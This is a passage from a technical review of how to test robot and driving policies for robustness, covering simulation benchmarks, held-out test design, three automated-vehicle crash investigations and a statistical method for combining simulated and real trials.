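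Policies trained without the perturbed scenes scored between 15.6% (OpenVLA) and 69.6% (OpenVLA-OFT) overall. In a preliminary test, changing the light lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 11 points with its wrist camera and by 27 points without it. Fei and colleagues suggest that lighting changes affect the close-up wrist view less. When they replaced the scene camera's image with a black one, three policies still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

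The team made training data by replaying recorded LIBERO movements in altered scenes and keeping the more than 20,000 attempts that succeeded. Replay works well when the lighting changes, because the correct movement stays the same. It works less well when the target object moves, and the team left such scenes out because automatically generated movements were unreliable. The training data also contained no changes to the arm's starting position.

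The team then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on these data for 100,000 steps. The table shows its success rates on the benchmark.

| Factor | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | 37.2 |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 10.7 |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 8.9 |
| Arm's starting position | 21.7% | 30.3% | 8.6 |
| Instruction wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 4.8 |
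| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 2.9 |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% | 2.2 |
| All variants | 67.9% | 79.5% | 11.6 |

Fei and colleagues describe this as robustness to "unseen environmental variations". The same pipeline made the training and test scenes, but with different textures, distractors, lighting values and noise levels. The training camera angles differed from the test angles by 5°, while the test moves the camera by 15° to 75°. Many test views may therefore lie close to a training view, and the 37-point gain could come largely from interpolating between familiar views. The Colosseum's experiment with all perturbations switched on during training had the same weakness.

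The arm's starting position is more informative because the training data did not vary it. The gain of 8.6 points is too large to be chance over 1,550 variants, so some of the benefit may have carried over to an untrained factor. However, the policy still failed in about 70% of trials, and UniVLA reached 46.2% on this factor without the perturbed data. The extra 100,000 training steps, which the original network did not receive, could also account for part of every gain in the table.

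The language score's rise to 85.8% doesn't show that the retrained policy understands language better, because a policy that ignores its instructions can pass a test that only rewords them. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks when it received no instruction. When the team changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and policies usually went for the original object.

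These scores should be reported with the training data. *DIVA* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used LIBERO-Plus to test a policy trained only on standard LIBERO demonstrations. Its method estimates which image patches matter for the instruction and weakens the others inside the network. This raised OpenVLA-OFT's score from 69.6% to 72.6%. The gain is much smaller than 11.6 points, but the policy cannot have achieved it by learning the perturbation generator. A leaderboard that ranked 79.5% above 72.6% without listing the training data would hide this difference.

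All of these LIBERO-Plus scores come from simulation, so they cannot show whether the retrained policy would keep any of its advantage if someone moved a real camera.

### Faults that leave the image unchanged

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is another benchmark built on the same tasks. It kept the tasks fixed and varied 11 properties of the robot's hardware and set-up, including camera mounts, calibration, the strength of the arm's movements and wear on the gripper pads. It tested nine VLAs, with 500 attempts for each combination of task group, factor and severity, or 881,500 in all.

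The table shows three of the 11 factors, along with the average success across all 11 for the eight VLAs that ran on every task group.

| Severity | Scene camera turned by | Commands rotated by | Robot base moved and turned by | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | | | | 0.932 |
| 1 | 2° | 2° | 1 cm, 2° | 0.914 |
| 2 | 5° | 5° | 2 cm, 5° | 0.845 |
| 3 | 10° | 10° | 5 cm, 10° | 0.767 |
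| 4 | 15° | 15° | 10 cm, 15° | 0.591 |
| 5 | 25° | 25° | 15 cm, 25° | 0.509 |

The averages show how quickly these policies fail as the set-up changes. They are not estimates of how often the policies would fail in a factory, since Cui and colleagues do not claim that these levels match the drift on working robots.

Some of the faults change what a camera records, and others don't. Consider an error in calibration between the camera and the arm. The benchmark simulates it by rotating every commanded movement about the vertical axis:

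a′ = R(θ) a

Here a is the movement the policy commands, R(θ) is a rotation by θ, and a′ is the movement the arm makes. Suppose the gripper has to travel 10 cm straight ahead to reach a mug and θ is 15°. The arm moves 10 × cos 15° = 9.7 cm forward and 10 × sin 15° = 2.6 cm to the side, which is enough to miss the handle.

The first camera image is identical to the one from a healthy robot, so a policy trained on dim rooms and shifted cameras has no basis for commanding a different movement. The fault becomes visible only once the arm has moved to the wrong place. If the policy then uses a new image to command the remaining 2.6 cm, the same 15° error leaves the arm about 0.7 cm from the target. A policy that can correct itself this way may recover, but training on extra images of static scenes in different light does not produce that ability.

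To test this, Cui and colleagues compared the ordinary OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, the network that the LIBERO-Plus team trained on perturbations and released. The success rates below are averages over the five severity levels.

| Factor | Changes an image directly? | In the LIBERO-Plus training data? | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera's angle | Yes | Yes | 0.701 | 0.867 |
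| Scene camera's position | Yes | Yes | 0.590 | 0.787 |
| Wrist camera's mount | Yes | No | 0.730 | 0.723 |
| Robot base's position | Yes | No | 0.589 | 0.608 |
| Table height | Yes | No | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Rotated commands | No | No | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| Command strength | No | No | 0.910 | 0.911 |
| Control rate | No | No | 0.661 | 0.653 |

OFT-Plus did much better when the scene camera moved but no better when the commands were wrong. Cui and colleagues conclude that robustness learned from visual changes does not transfer to faults that leave the image unchanged. But the training also barely helped when the wrist camera, the base or the table moved, and the images do show those changes. The results therefore support the broader conclusion that the training helped with the kinds of change it contained, and that invisibility explains only some of the remaining failures.

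An earlier pilot by the same team supports the same conclusion. The team retrained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations with randomly placed cameras. The policy improved on camera faults in the two task groups that supplied those demonstrations, but not on faults that affect only movement. Its overall robustness score fell.

Commanding the arm differently seems to help more with calibration. X-VLA outputs a target position for the gripper instead of a small movement from its current position. It succeeded in 96.8% of attempts with rotated commands, compared with 97.6% in the nominal condition. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed goal lets the arm keep reducing the remaining error, whereas errors in a series of small movements can build up. However, X-VLA was also trained on different data from the other policies, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

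The effect of a fault also depends on where it enters the system. When the team added random errors of typically 2 cm to the arm position reported to OpenVLA-OFT, the policy still succeeded in 96% of attempts on one task group. Success fell to 47% when the same errors affected the position used by the arm's controller. A faulty joint sensor on a real robot could corrupt both signals, so a test that corrupts only the policy's input would miss most of the drop in success.

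The tasks are still possible under the severe faults if the controller corrects for them. When the team replayed human demonstrations with the rotation reversed to cancel the fault, the replays succeeded about as often as those on the unperturbed robot.

### Severity and success

Most policies in LIBERO-RIG got worse as a fault grew, but not always steadily. In 222 of the 304 combinations of policy, task group and factor, success never rose from one severity to the next. In the other 82 it rose at least once, although many of these rises were small enough to be noise.

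In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs on LIBERO tasks under 22 perturbations at three severities, with 200 attempts for each combination. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 95.0% of unperturbed attempts, but in 62.0%, 66.5% and 61.0% of attempts under mild, medium and strong changes in brightness.

The rise in the middle is nine attempts out of 200, which chance could easily produce, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The software also randomly darkened or brightened the scene, so each score mixes two changes. The results show that a tester cannot assume the strongest setting will give the lowest success rate, but they don't show that GR00T N1.7 does better with a medium change.

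Other reversals are harder to dismiss. π0.5 succeeded in 75.5% of attempts with one distractor object in the scene, 82.0% with three and 93.0% with five. Chance is unlikely to explain the 17.5-point gain, even though this is one of the largest reversals among 154 sets of scores. Chen and colleagues mention that a perturbation can accidentally help a policy along its path, but they do not establish what caused this gain.

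The large drop from the nominal condition to the mildest perturbations also needs explaining. Saving the images as high-quality JPEGs (quality setting 90) reduced GR00T N1.7's success to 61.5%. That change is hardly visible, yet it lowered success as much as the strongest change in brightness. Several other mild perturbations also lowered this policy's success by about 30 points. Something common to all the perturbed runs may have lowered the scores, so comparisons between severities are probably more reliable than the sizes of the drops from the nominal condition.

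LIBERO-RIG and LIBERO-MOR both tested the same released OpenVLA-OFT network with random errors in the reported arm position. The network succeeded in 94.7% of attempts in LIBERO-RIG, where the errors were typically 5 cm and 8°, but in only 52.0% in LIBERO-MOR, where they were just 1 cm and 5°. The two benchmarks use the same simulated tasks and give the factor nearly the same name. Differences in how they connect the policy to the simulator may explain the disagreement, but neither paper identifies the cause. An engineer who ran only one of the benchmarks could draw the wrong conclusion about the arm-position sensor.

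### Synthetic variation that helped real robots

Training on synthetic variation can still improve a policy's performance on a real robot, even though it makes the matching synthetic test less informative.

Kim and colleagues changed the appearance of recorded demonstrations without simulating the scene. In ReShoot, a vision-language model describes the recorded scene and changes one detail in the description, such as the colour of a bowl. A video generator then redraws the footage from both cameras, guided by the outlines in the original frames. The robot's recorded movements stay the same, and the vision-language model rewrites the instruction if necessary.

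The team tested the results on two real robot arms. For the first, they recorded 43 demonstrations with a red cube and made one copy of each with a blue cube. For the second, they recorded 100 demonstrations with black objects and made seven recoloured copies of each.

| Real-robot test | Recorded demonstrations only | With re-rendered copies |
|---|---|---|
| First arm, red cube as in the recordings | 14 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
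| First arm, blue cube with a red one beside it | 0 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Second arm, black objects as in the recordings | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| Second arm, recoloured objects | 0 of 40 | 47.5% of 40 |

The gains on recoloured objects are far too large to be chance. In tests with physical objects and real cameras, the policies handled colours for which they had no real demonstrations. Kim and colleagues needed no further time on the robot, whereas the RoboART team collected new demonstrations in the conditions where it predicted its policy would be weak.

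The drop from 14 to 10 successes with the red cube could be chance, but 20 attempts are too few to rule out a real decline. The tests changed the same thing as the training copies, so they show that synthetic recolouring prepares a robot for real recolouring, but not that it prepares it for glare, a moved camera or a loose gripper. Kim and colleagues did not compare their method with simple colour changes to the whole image, so this simpler method might have provided part of the benefit.

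Their simulated results are better evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar changes, because the training data came from a video generator and the test came from the LIBERO-Plus simulator. On a sample of 2,395 LIBERO-Plus variants, success rose from 82.3% to 85.5%. Both policies trained for the same number of steps, so extra training does not explain the gain. The largest gain, 22.5 points, came when the camera moved, although ReShoot never deliberately moves the camera. Kim and colleagues believe that redrawing the whole scene made the policy rely less on surface appearance.

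The method did not improve success under changed lighting, and success with reworded instructions fell, probably because the rewritten training instructions differed from those in the test. A policy trained only on re-rendered episodes succeeded on 64.3% of the LIBERO-Plus sample, much worse than one trained on the recordings. The generated images seem to work best when added to real recordings.

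The DIVA experiments are a useful comparison because they involved no training on perturbed scenes. Feng and colleagues also trained DIVA and OpenVLA-OFT on the same real demonstrations and ran both on a physical arm, with new distractors or an unfamiliar tabletop. DIVA succeeded more often in every combination of task and condition, with 25 attempts for each. This matches its small gain on LIBERO-Plus, but two policies would rank in the same order half the time by chance, so the match only weakly supports the benchmark's ranking.

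### Separating training from testing

Before training, the engineer should decide which changes to hold out for the test. These should be whole factors, with closely related factors kept on the same side of the split. New random values for the same factors are not enough, as the camera results in LIBERO-Plus show. Laugros and colleagues found that training on one image filter can help with another, and OFT-Plus did better than OpenVLA-OFT when the scene camera's field of view changed (92.2% compared with 87.4%). A test that holds out the field of view while training varies the camera's distance would therefore be too easy.

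For a household arm, an engineer might train one policy on changes in lighting, texture and object colour, and hold out all changes to the cameras and the robot's calibration. A second policy could train on the camera changes and hold out the lighting changes. This takes more computation than one large training run, but it shows whether training on one group of changes makes a policy robust to another.

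The next set of tests should use a factor the policy was trained on, but generate it with different software. If the policy was trained with one simulator's lighting, the test could use relit photographs or another simulator with a different renderer. A policy that improves only under the original simulator's lighting has probably learned something about that software. The second generator will also have faults, so different results on the two do not show which is closer to reality.

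Answering that question requires tests under real conditions. The engineer can keep some real lamps, tablecloths, mugs and camera positions out of training and use them only for testing. The engineer can even test a hidden calibration fault on a real arm by using software to rotate the commands by a few degrees while the arm moves slowly. The table shows how to interpret improvements on each kind of test.

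| Test | Shared with training | What an improvement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New settings of the trained factors | Factors and generator | The policy has learned these changes as this generator makes them |
| Held-out factors | Generator | Some robustness extends to other changes in the same simulator |
| Trained factors from a second generator | Factors | The benefit does not depend on one piece of software |
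| Trained factors in real scenes | Factors | The synthetic training helps with the real version of the change |
| Held-out factors in real scenes | Neither | The policy may cope better with changes that nobody trained it for |

Suppose the success rate rises by 30 points on new settings of the trained factors, 12 points on a second generator and 8 points in real scenes with the same factors. The 8-point gain is the best estimate of the benefit to the robot's users. The difference between 30 and 12 suggests that much of the 30-point gain was specific to the first generator.

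The comparison also needs a control policy trained for just as long on ordinary demonstrations. Without one, gains from extra training can be mistaken for robustness. The real-robot tests also need about 90 attempts per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 50% to 70%, far more than most of those described so far used.

Some held-out tests should combine factors. Let s₀ be the nominal success rate, s₁ and s₂ the rates under two separate perturbations, and s₁₂ the rate under both. If each perturbation removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present, then:

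s₁₂ = s₁ × s₂ / s₀

If a policy succeeds 90% of the time without perturbations and 60% of the time under each of two perturbations alone, the formula gives 40% for the pair. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of perturbations on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 attempts per condition, and found that success rates were consistently lower than such a calculation predicts. A policy that passes separate tests for a moved camera and a blurred image may therefore still fail when a knock to the camera causes both.

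A test is held out only if nobody uses its results to adjust the training. An engineer who tries ten training recipes and keeps the one that scores best under the reserved lamps has partly fitted the policy to those lamps. Kadian and colleagues had a similar problem when they tuned a simulator and measured the improvement on the same real runs. The simplest remedy is to reserve some real conditions until the training recipe is final, and to replace them once they have influenced a decision.

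## Failures of automated vehicles on public roads

Holding conditions out of training helps only with conditions an engineer has thought of. Accidents on public roads reveal others, and for a few accidents, investigators have published what the vehicle's software was doing in the last seconds. Three of these cases show whether varying light and occlusion in test images would have exposed the failure beforehand.

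A synthetic test can miss a real failure because nobody included the condition that caused it, or because the simulation omits one of that condition's effects on a real sensor. The failure can also arise after perception, in the software that predicts how objects will move and controls the vehicle. More realistic images help only when the simulation omits a sensor effect.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian with a changing label

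On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, which used a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

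The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
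| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its classification. It typically predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other" and treated it as static. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

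The software needs at least two positions to calculate a person's speed. Suppose a person crosses a road at 1.5 metres per second. Two positions recorded half a second apart differ by 0.75 metres, so the software can calculate the speed and predict that the person will be 4.5 metres further across in three seconds, slightly more than the width of a lane on the Tempe road. If the software then changes its classification of the person, it has only one position left and cannot calculate a speed, so it predicts that the person will stay still.

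A correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from their measured movement only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about needless hard braking, so it had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second. By then, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up. In that situation, it was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would still have been travelling at 30 to 35 mph at impact without the one-second delay. Most of the time available for stopping had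 already passed in the four seconds before the system detected the emergency, when it was predicting her path incorrectly.

The radar and lidar had detected the woman well before she became visible in the forward camera's recording, only about two seconds before impact. Better night images alone would therefore not have fixed the path prediction, although darker test images might have revealed a weakness in the cameras. An occlusion test would have been even less relevant, because nothing blocked the car's view of her.

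The choice of score also matters. The system would have passed a test of whether it detected an object. A classification test that included a person pushing a bicycle might have revealed the wrong labels, but not that each new label erased the earlier positions. That failure appears only when the test runs over time and includes path prediction.

A suitable test would run the whole driving system in simulation while a person pushes a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The tester would vary the person's speed and starting point and measure how close the car comes. A less demanding test needs no images. The tester gives the prediction software a correct record of the person's positions, changes only the label at random moments, and checks whether the software still predicts a crossing.

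Uber already had the information needed to design these tests. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included motorized dummies that simulated such pedestrians. Uber's cars had also driven the route about 50,000 times. However, the software's path predictions did not account for such crossings.

After the crash, Uber simulated it with newer software that kept each object's earlier positions and allowed for people crossing the road anywhere. The simulated system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This result would be stronger evidence that the changes helped if the old software had failed in the same simulation, but the NTSB's account mentions no such check.

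Volvo simulated its emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving. In the simulation, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it could not test whether darkness would have delayed detection. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, provided better evidence by testing a real Volvo of the same model on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

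### San Francisco, 2023: driving on after a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then started moving and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned two reviews. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials and explicitly left the safety of the cars to engineers. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes, but its published analysis is heavily redacted, as Stanford CIS (2024), a centre at Stanford Law School, points out. There is therefore less public evidence than for Tempe, and it comes from a firm that Cruise hired. The technical details below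 come from press summaries of Exponent's findings.

The Cruise car had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the Nissan hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, so an ordinary pedestrian-detection test would probably have found no problem.

The important errors came after the Cruise car hit the woman. Carrier Management (2024) lists three: the system failed to detect where she was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got the car's own position wrong. The system also classified the crash as a side impact. Exponent's report, as quoted in Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*, found that this classification led the car to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The car dragged her as it pulled over, a maneuver that makes sense after a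 minor scrape because it clears the road.

The accident therefore involved both perception failures and a response that was safe only if the car's perception was correct. If the car had stayed in place after any contact with a pedestrian, the other errors would not have led to the dragging.

A standard occlusion test puts an object between the camera and a target some distance away. Here, the car's own body would have hidden much or all of the woman. If part of her was still visible to a camera, testing with images of people partly hidden by the car might have revealed the detection failure. If she was completely hidden, no image test could have helped, and the system would have needed to use its earlier tracking, because a person who disappears from view at the moment of an impact is probably very close to the car.

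A better test would start at the moment of collision. In simulation, the tester could vary the point of contact, the person's final position, how much of the person the cameras show, and the error in the car's estimate of its own position. The car would pass only if it stayed still until someone confirmed that moving was safe. The tester should also feed the car wrong reports of the point of contact, because a simulator with perfect collision data would never produce them.

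Few testers would have thought of a pedestrian thrown from one car into the path of another. But they could have asked when pulling over is more dangerous than stopping in place, and they would soon have thought of a person trapped under the car, without having to imagine how the person got there.

### Tesla: glare, fog and airborne dust

The Tesla investigation is closer to an ordinary image test because it concerns conditions that degrade camera images. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a camera-only driver assistance system that a driver must supervise. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

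The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, a Tesla killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, the agency had identified nine crashes and planned to analyse six more incidents that might be related.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

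A robustness test that measures only the drop in detection would show how often FSD fails to detect a vehicle in fog, but not whether the warning comes early enough for the driver to act.

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (67 mph) towards a stationary vehicle that fog hides until it is 60 metres away. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 45 metres before braking. Braking at 7 metres per second squared then takes 30² / (2 × 7) = 64 metres, for a total of 109 metres. If the software warns the driver only when the other vehicle appears, the car will hit it at about 26 metres per second (59 mph). The software therefore has to warn the driver about the fog itself, before an obstacle is visible.

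Testers could use synthetic fog and glare to look for late warnings, but finding none would prove little. Simple fog filters barely predicted how segmentation networks ranked in real fog, and simulated cameras often lack lens flare. Tesla has also said that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The name suggests that the software uses sensor readings taken before the usual image processing. If so, applying a filter to processed images would not test the network's actual input.

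Recordings of real drives into low sun, fog and dust would be a better starting point, because they include the real sensor's response and replaying them puts nobody at risk. An engineer can run them through the warning software and measure the delay between the first loss of visibility and the alert. A track test with a soft dummy vehicle could then show whether a driver has time to brake after the alert.

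NHTSA describes such conditions as relatively common, so designing these tests did not require imagining a rare event. Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023 to the agency. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but not that it would have prevented them.

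In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, a step that typically comes before a recall (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*). In the latest confirmed step, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter on 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, which still refers to an "alleged defect". NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August to respond.

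The letter asks for Tesla's tests and simulations of reduced visibility, and for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the data used to train and test the warning software. It also asks how long the system takes to recognize poor visibility and alert the driver, and about a 2024 update that changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An image test could not show whether drivers notice a silent yellow alert.

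### Finding conditions that nobody listed

Pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and drivers facing low sun are familiar hazards, but a test plan may omit them because the people who know about them do not write it. Uber's operators used a tablet to mark unusual events and odd behaviour by the car. Such records can suggest new tests, as can near misses and accident reports from other companies. But operators would have had little reason to mark a wrong label or path prediction that had no visible effect on the car.

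The San Francisco accident is harder to anticipate because several things went wrong together. Suppose a tester has ten factors with three settings each. Testing each factor separately takes 30 conditions, testing every pair takes 45 × 9 = 405, and testing every group of three takes 120 × 27 = 3,240. Search tools such as the one Fremont and colleagues used can focus on the most dangerous combinations, but only of factors that someone has listed.

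Engineers can examine the software's assumptions to find test conditions that a list of hazards leaves out. Uber's system treated unknown objects as static, so an engineer could have tested it with an unknown object that moved. Cruise's system pulled over after what it classified as a side impact, so an engineer could have tested what it did when that classification was wrong. The number of such assumptions is limited, and engineers can test them without predicting the exact chain of events that would make them fail.

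This is harder with a robot policy that turns images directly into movements, because its assumptions are not written down as rules. Engineers have to infer them from its behaviour, for instance by checking whether it still accounts for an object that has just gone out of view. Simulated tests that score the whole task at least include errors in choosing movements, which single-image tests leave out.

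### Misses without a rate

Accident reports can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often a synthetic test would miss it. As with the track tests at GoMentum, measuring that rate requires cases that looked safe in simulation, but accident investigators start with the failures.

Uber's records list 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. These figures do not measure how often the software misclassified a pedestrian without causing a crash.

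In the Tesla case, even the number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. In its July letter, the agency asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which could help it calculate a crash rate per mile. Calculating a miss rate would also require the number of drives through glare, fog or dust that ended safely and the results of matching synthetic tests.

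The developers may also have simulated some of these conditions without publishing the results. The three cases therefore show what a test limited to light and occlusion would probably have missed, but not what the companies' own tests missed. If a company had seen a failure in simulation and kept its cars on the road anyway, the test would have worked and the company's decision would have been the mistake.

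## SureSim: combining simulated trials with a few real ones

A developer who needs to know a robot's success rate before release usually has many simulated trials, which may be biased, and few real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) introduces SureSim, which combines the two. The many simulated trials give a first estimate, and a small set of paired real and simulated trials corrects it. The method addresses the size of a failure, which is the most demanding of the three claims a test can support. It does not need an accurate simulator, although a poor one saves few or no real trials.

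### Correcting the simulated average

SureSim applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a few reliable measurements with many easily obtained predictions. Astronomers, for example, can classify a few galaxies by eye, have a vision model classify those and many more, and use the galaxies classified both ways to correct for the model's errors. SureSim uses real robot trials as the measurements and simulated trials as the predictions.

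Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 40 further paired trials, it succeeds 27 times in simulation and 23 times on the real arm, so the simulator was 10 points too optimistic. The corrected estimate is 60%. In general:

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ sⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (tᵢ − sᵢ)

The first sum covers the scores s from N simulated trials, and the second covers the differences between real scores t and simulated scores s in n paired trials. If the two sets of trials are independent, the variance of the estimate is:

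Var(s)/N + Var(t − s)/n

Extra simulated trials shrink only the first term. The second depends on how much the simulator's error varies from trial to trial. If the simulator scored every trial exactly 0.2 too high, Var(t − s) would be zero and the correction would be perfect. If it often succeeds where the real robot fails, and vice versa, Var(t − s) can exceed Var(t), and the developer would get a better estimate from the real trials alone.

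Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ to deal with unhelpful predictions:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ + λ [(1/N) Σⱼ sⱼ − (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ]

Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and λ = 0 gives the plain average of the real trials. When simulated trials are unlimited, the best λ is Cov(s, t)/Var(s), which reduces the variance of the estimate to (1 − ρ²) Var(t)/n, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real scores on single trials. Without a simulator, reaching the same variance would take n/(1 − ρ²) real trials.

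### What 40 real trials are worth

Suppose real and simulated success rates are both 60%, and the two outcomes agree in 80% of paired trials. Both succeed in 50% of pairs, both fail in 30%, and each succeeds alone in 10%. The covariance is 0.50 − 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.14 and each variance is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so ρ = 0.14/0.24, or about 0.58. With the best weight on the simulated results, 40 real trials give the same precision as 40/(1 − ρ²) = 40/(1 − 0.34), or about 61, real trials without simulation. At full weight, the variance of the differences is 0.20, so the 40 trials are equivalent to 40 × 0.24/0.20 = 48.

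The table repeats the calculation for other levels of agreement, with both success rates still at 60% and unlimited simulated trials.

| Paired trials that agree | Correlation ρ | Value of 40 real trials, full weight | Value of 40 real trials, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.79 | 96 | 107 |
| 80% | 0.58 | 48 | 61 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 32 | 47 |
| 60% | 0.17 | 24 | 41 |

At 70% agreement, giving the simulator full weight reduces precision as much as discarding eight of the 40 real trials. At 80% agreement, even the best weight only shrinks the margin of error from about 15 points either way to about 12, no matter how many simulated trials the developer adds.

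Developers normally estimate the best weight from the same few real trials, and Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this adds error. The result in *PPI++* that its intervals always improve on those from real data alone holds only for large samples. For normally distributed scores and unlimited predictions, Mani and colleagues calculate that the weighted estimate improves on the plain average only if ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.16 with 40 real trials and 0.35 with ten.

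Using the same trials to choose the weight and to calculate the average can also make the interval too narrow. A common remedy is to split the real trials in half, choose the weight on one half, apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results. This raises the threshold to 0.24 for 40 trials and 0.58 for ten, so with only ten real trials the simulator in the worked example would barely meet the threshold. Success and failure are not normally distributed, so these thresholds are a rough guide.

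### The saving on a real arm

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a Franka arm and a simulated copy of it. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulated trials, they used up to about 2,100 other 3D models.

The first policy, a diffusion policy, was trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate and tested on the other objects. The second, π0, was trained further on 40 demonstrations for each of seven objects and had to put various objects into a box. Both received partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. Badithela and colleagues gave the simulator full weight and calculated 90% confidence intervals from 60 paired trials.

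| Policy | Average real score | Correlation ρ | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| π0, without the hardest position | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the diffusion policy, each of the 60 "trials" was one object, scored as the average of five real attempts, so the experiment took 300 real attempts. SureSim narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. By the usual square-root rule, matching that precision with real trials alone would have taken about 82 objects.

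The variances in the table suggest a larger saving, since 60 × 0.104/0.054 is about 116. Much of the shortfall probably arises because SureSim's intervals have to be wider to be valid for any number of trials, not just large samples.

More simulated trials would not have closed the gap. With π0 and four positions, the interval had almost stopped shrinking after 500 extra simulated trials. Even when the team reused its objects to reach 50,000 simulated trials, the 60 pairs limited how narrow the interval could get.

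The last row matters most for anyone certifying a reliable robot. In that row, π0 nearly always succeeded, so its real scores hardly varied, and the simulator could not predict the few failures. With λ = 1, simulation added more noise than information. This is only one example, but a robot that is nearly ready for release will often have a success rate in this range.

### Why agreement between averages is not enough

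Many of the high correlations in robot testing are between averages. *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), for instance, reports a Pearson correlation of 0.97 over 22 combinations of robot and task. Neither this figure nor the strong correlations in REALM show how many real trials simulation can save. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly distinguishes agreement on policies from agreement on single episodes.

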